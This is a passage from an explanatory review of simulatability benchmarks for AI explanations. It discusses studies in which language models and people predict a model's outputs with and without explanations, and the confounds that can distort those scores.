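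One of their examples suggests why. The reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the new question was when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini had learned a fact about the passage that would help it predict any competent reader's answer.

The normalized gain can also fall when a model becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow its own stated rules. Predictors' accuracy without seeing the rules rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rules to improve it. Researchers can avoid misreading such a result by reporting accuracy with and without the rules alongside the gain.

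### When the predictor doesn't need the explanation

A strong predictor may already behave much like the model it is predicting. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* tested this with text classifiers. It used Hase and Bansal's even split of right and wrong outputs, so a predictor that always gave the true class would score 50%. Language models given only the task and the class names, without examples or explanations, scored over 70% on several datasets, which requires reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

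The even split therefore works for a birdwatcher whose mistakes are unrelated to the network's, but not for a predictor that tends to make the same mistakes as the network.

Because so much of the score was settled in advance, the quality of the explanation made little difference. For one classifier of medical biographies, one explanation method linked "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The predictor scored 71.2% with both. Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally made it less accurate.

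Hiding the class names, so that "dentist" becomes "Class 1", creates another shortcut. The same team created a fake explanation method whose only concepts were the class names. It reveals that Class 1 means "dentist" but nothing about how the classifier works, and it scored higher than every real method. The team recommends including it as a control whenever the names are hidden, and using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. The benefit of explanations was clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

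They also recommend using several predictors, which protects against the quirks of one model but not against tendencies the models share. Three of the four predictors, for example, gave the same answer about 85% of the time. None had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also need them even less.

### Explanations that only a machine can use

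In the *ALMANACS* check, GPT-4 predicted best when it had the artificial model's weights and a score for each phrase it had seen, but people in the house-price experiments struggled with this kind of explanation.

Language models also handle long explanations well. In Hong and Roth's study, quoting three influential sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. A parameter search that maximised such a score could produce explanations with more detail than a person would read. A designer can limit explanations to what a person could read in the time available, but only a test with people can show whether the limit is low enough.

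Cues in the wording that people wouldn't notice are harder to rule out. One check is to paraphrase the explanation and see whether the score changes. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite the highlighted evidence as one fluent sentence, the gain fell to about 2 points. This shows that the score depends heavily on presentation, but it doesn't prove that the predictor relied on hidden cues, because the rewriting may have dropped useful details.

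As another check, Hong and Roth used student models trained on the explanations as predictors. For highlighted words and sentences, the results from the students and GPT-5-mini largely differed on which models' explanations were most helpful, although the comparison covered only three models.

### Do model predictors agree with people?

The most direct comparison is in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 volunteers and two language models predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference chance could easily produce with 700 answers in each round. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

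The language models seemed to benefit far more than people did. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, the stronger model, rose from 54% to 70%, averaged over seven kinds of follow-up question. But people had to guess when unsure, while the models could decline to answer and had those items marked wrong. GPT-4.1 declined 36% of the time without explanations and 19% with them. If each refusal counted as half right, like a coin toss, its accuracy would be 72% without explanations and 79% with them, and more than half of the apparent benefit would disappear.

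The models' predictions also often differed from people's. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on about 60% of the items and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, even though GPT-4.1 was the better predictor. Random guessing would give 50% agreement.

In *ALMANACS*, ten people spent 40 hours each predicting the behavior of one of the models on five of the topics. Overall, explanations made no clear difference for either people or GPT-4. However, GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic. On hiring decisions, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4, which predicted just as well without them. Mills and colleagues therefore think the benchmark is more likely to underrate a useful explanation than to overrate a useless one. When the predictor is a trained agent, an explanation can score well even though people can't use it.

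None of these studies checked a language model's score with the test that Zimmermann and colleagues used for single units in image networks. To do so, researchers would have a language model rank a few dozen explanation methods, then test the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked methods on people who had never seen them, with the same questions and the same rules about guessing.
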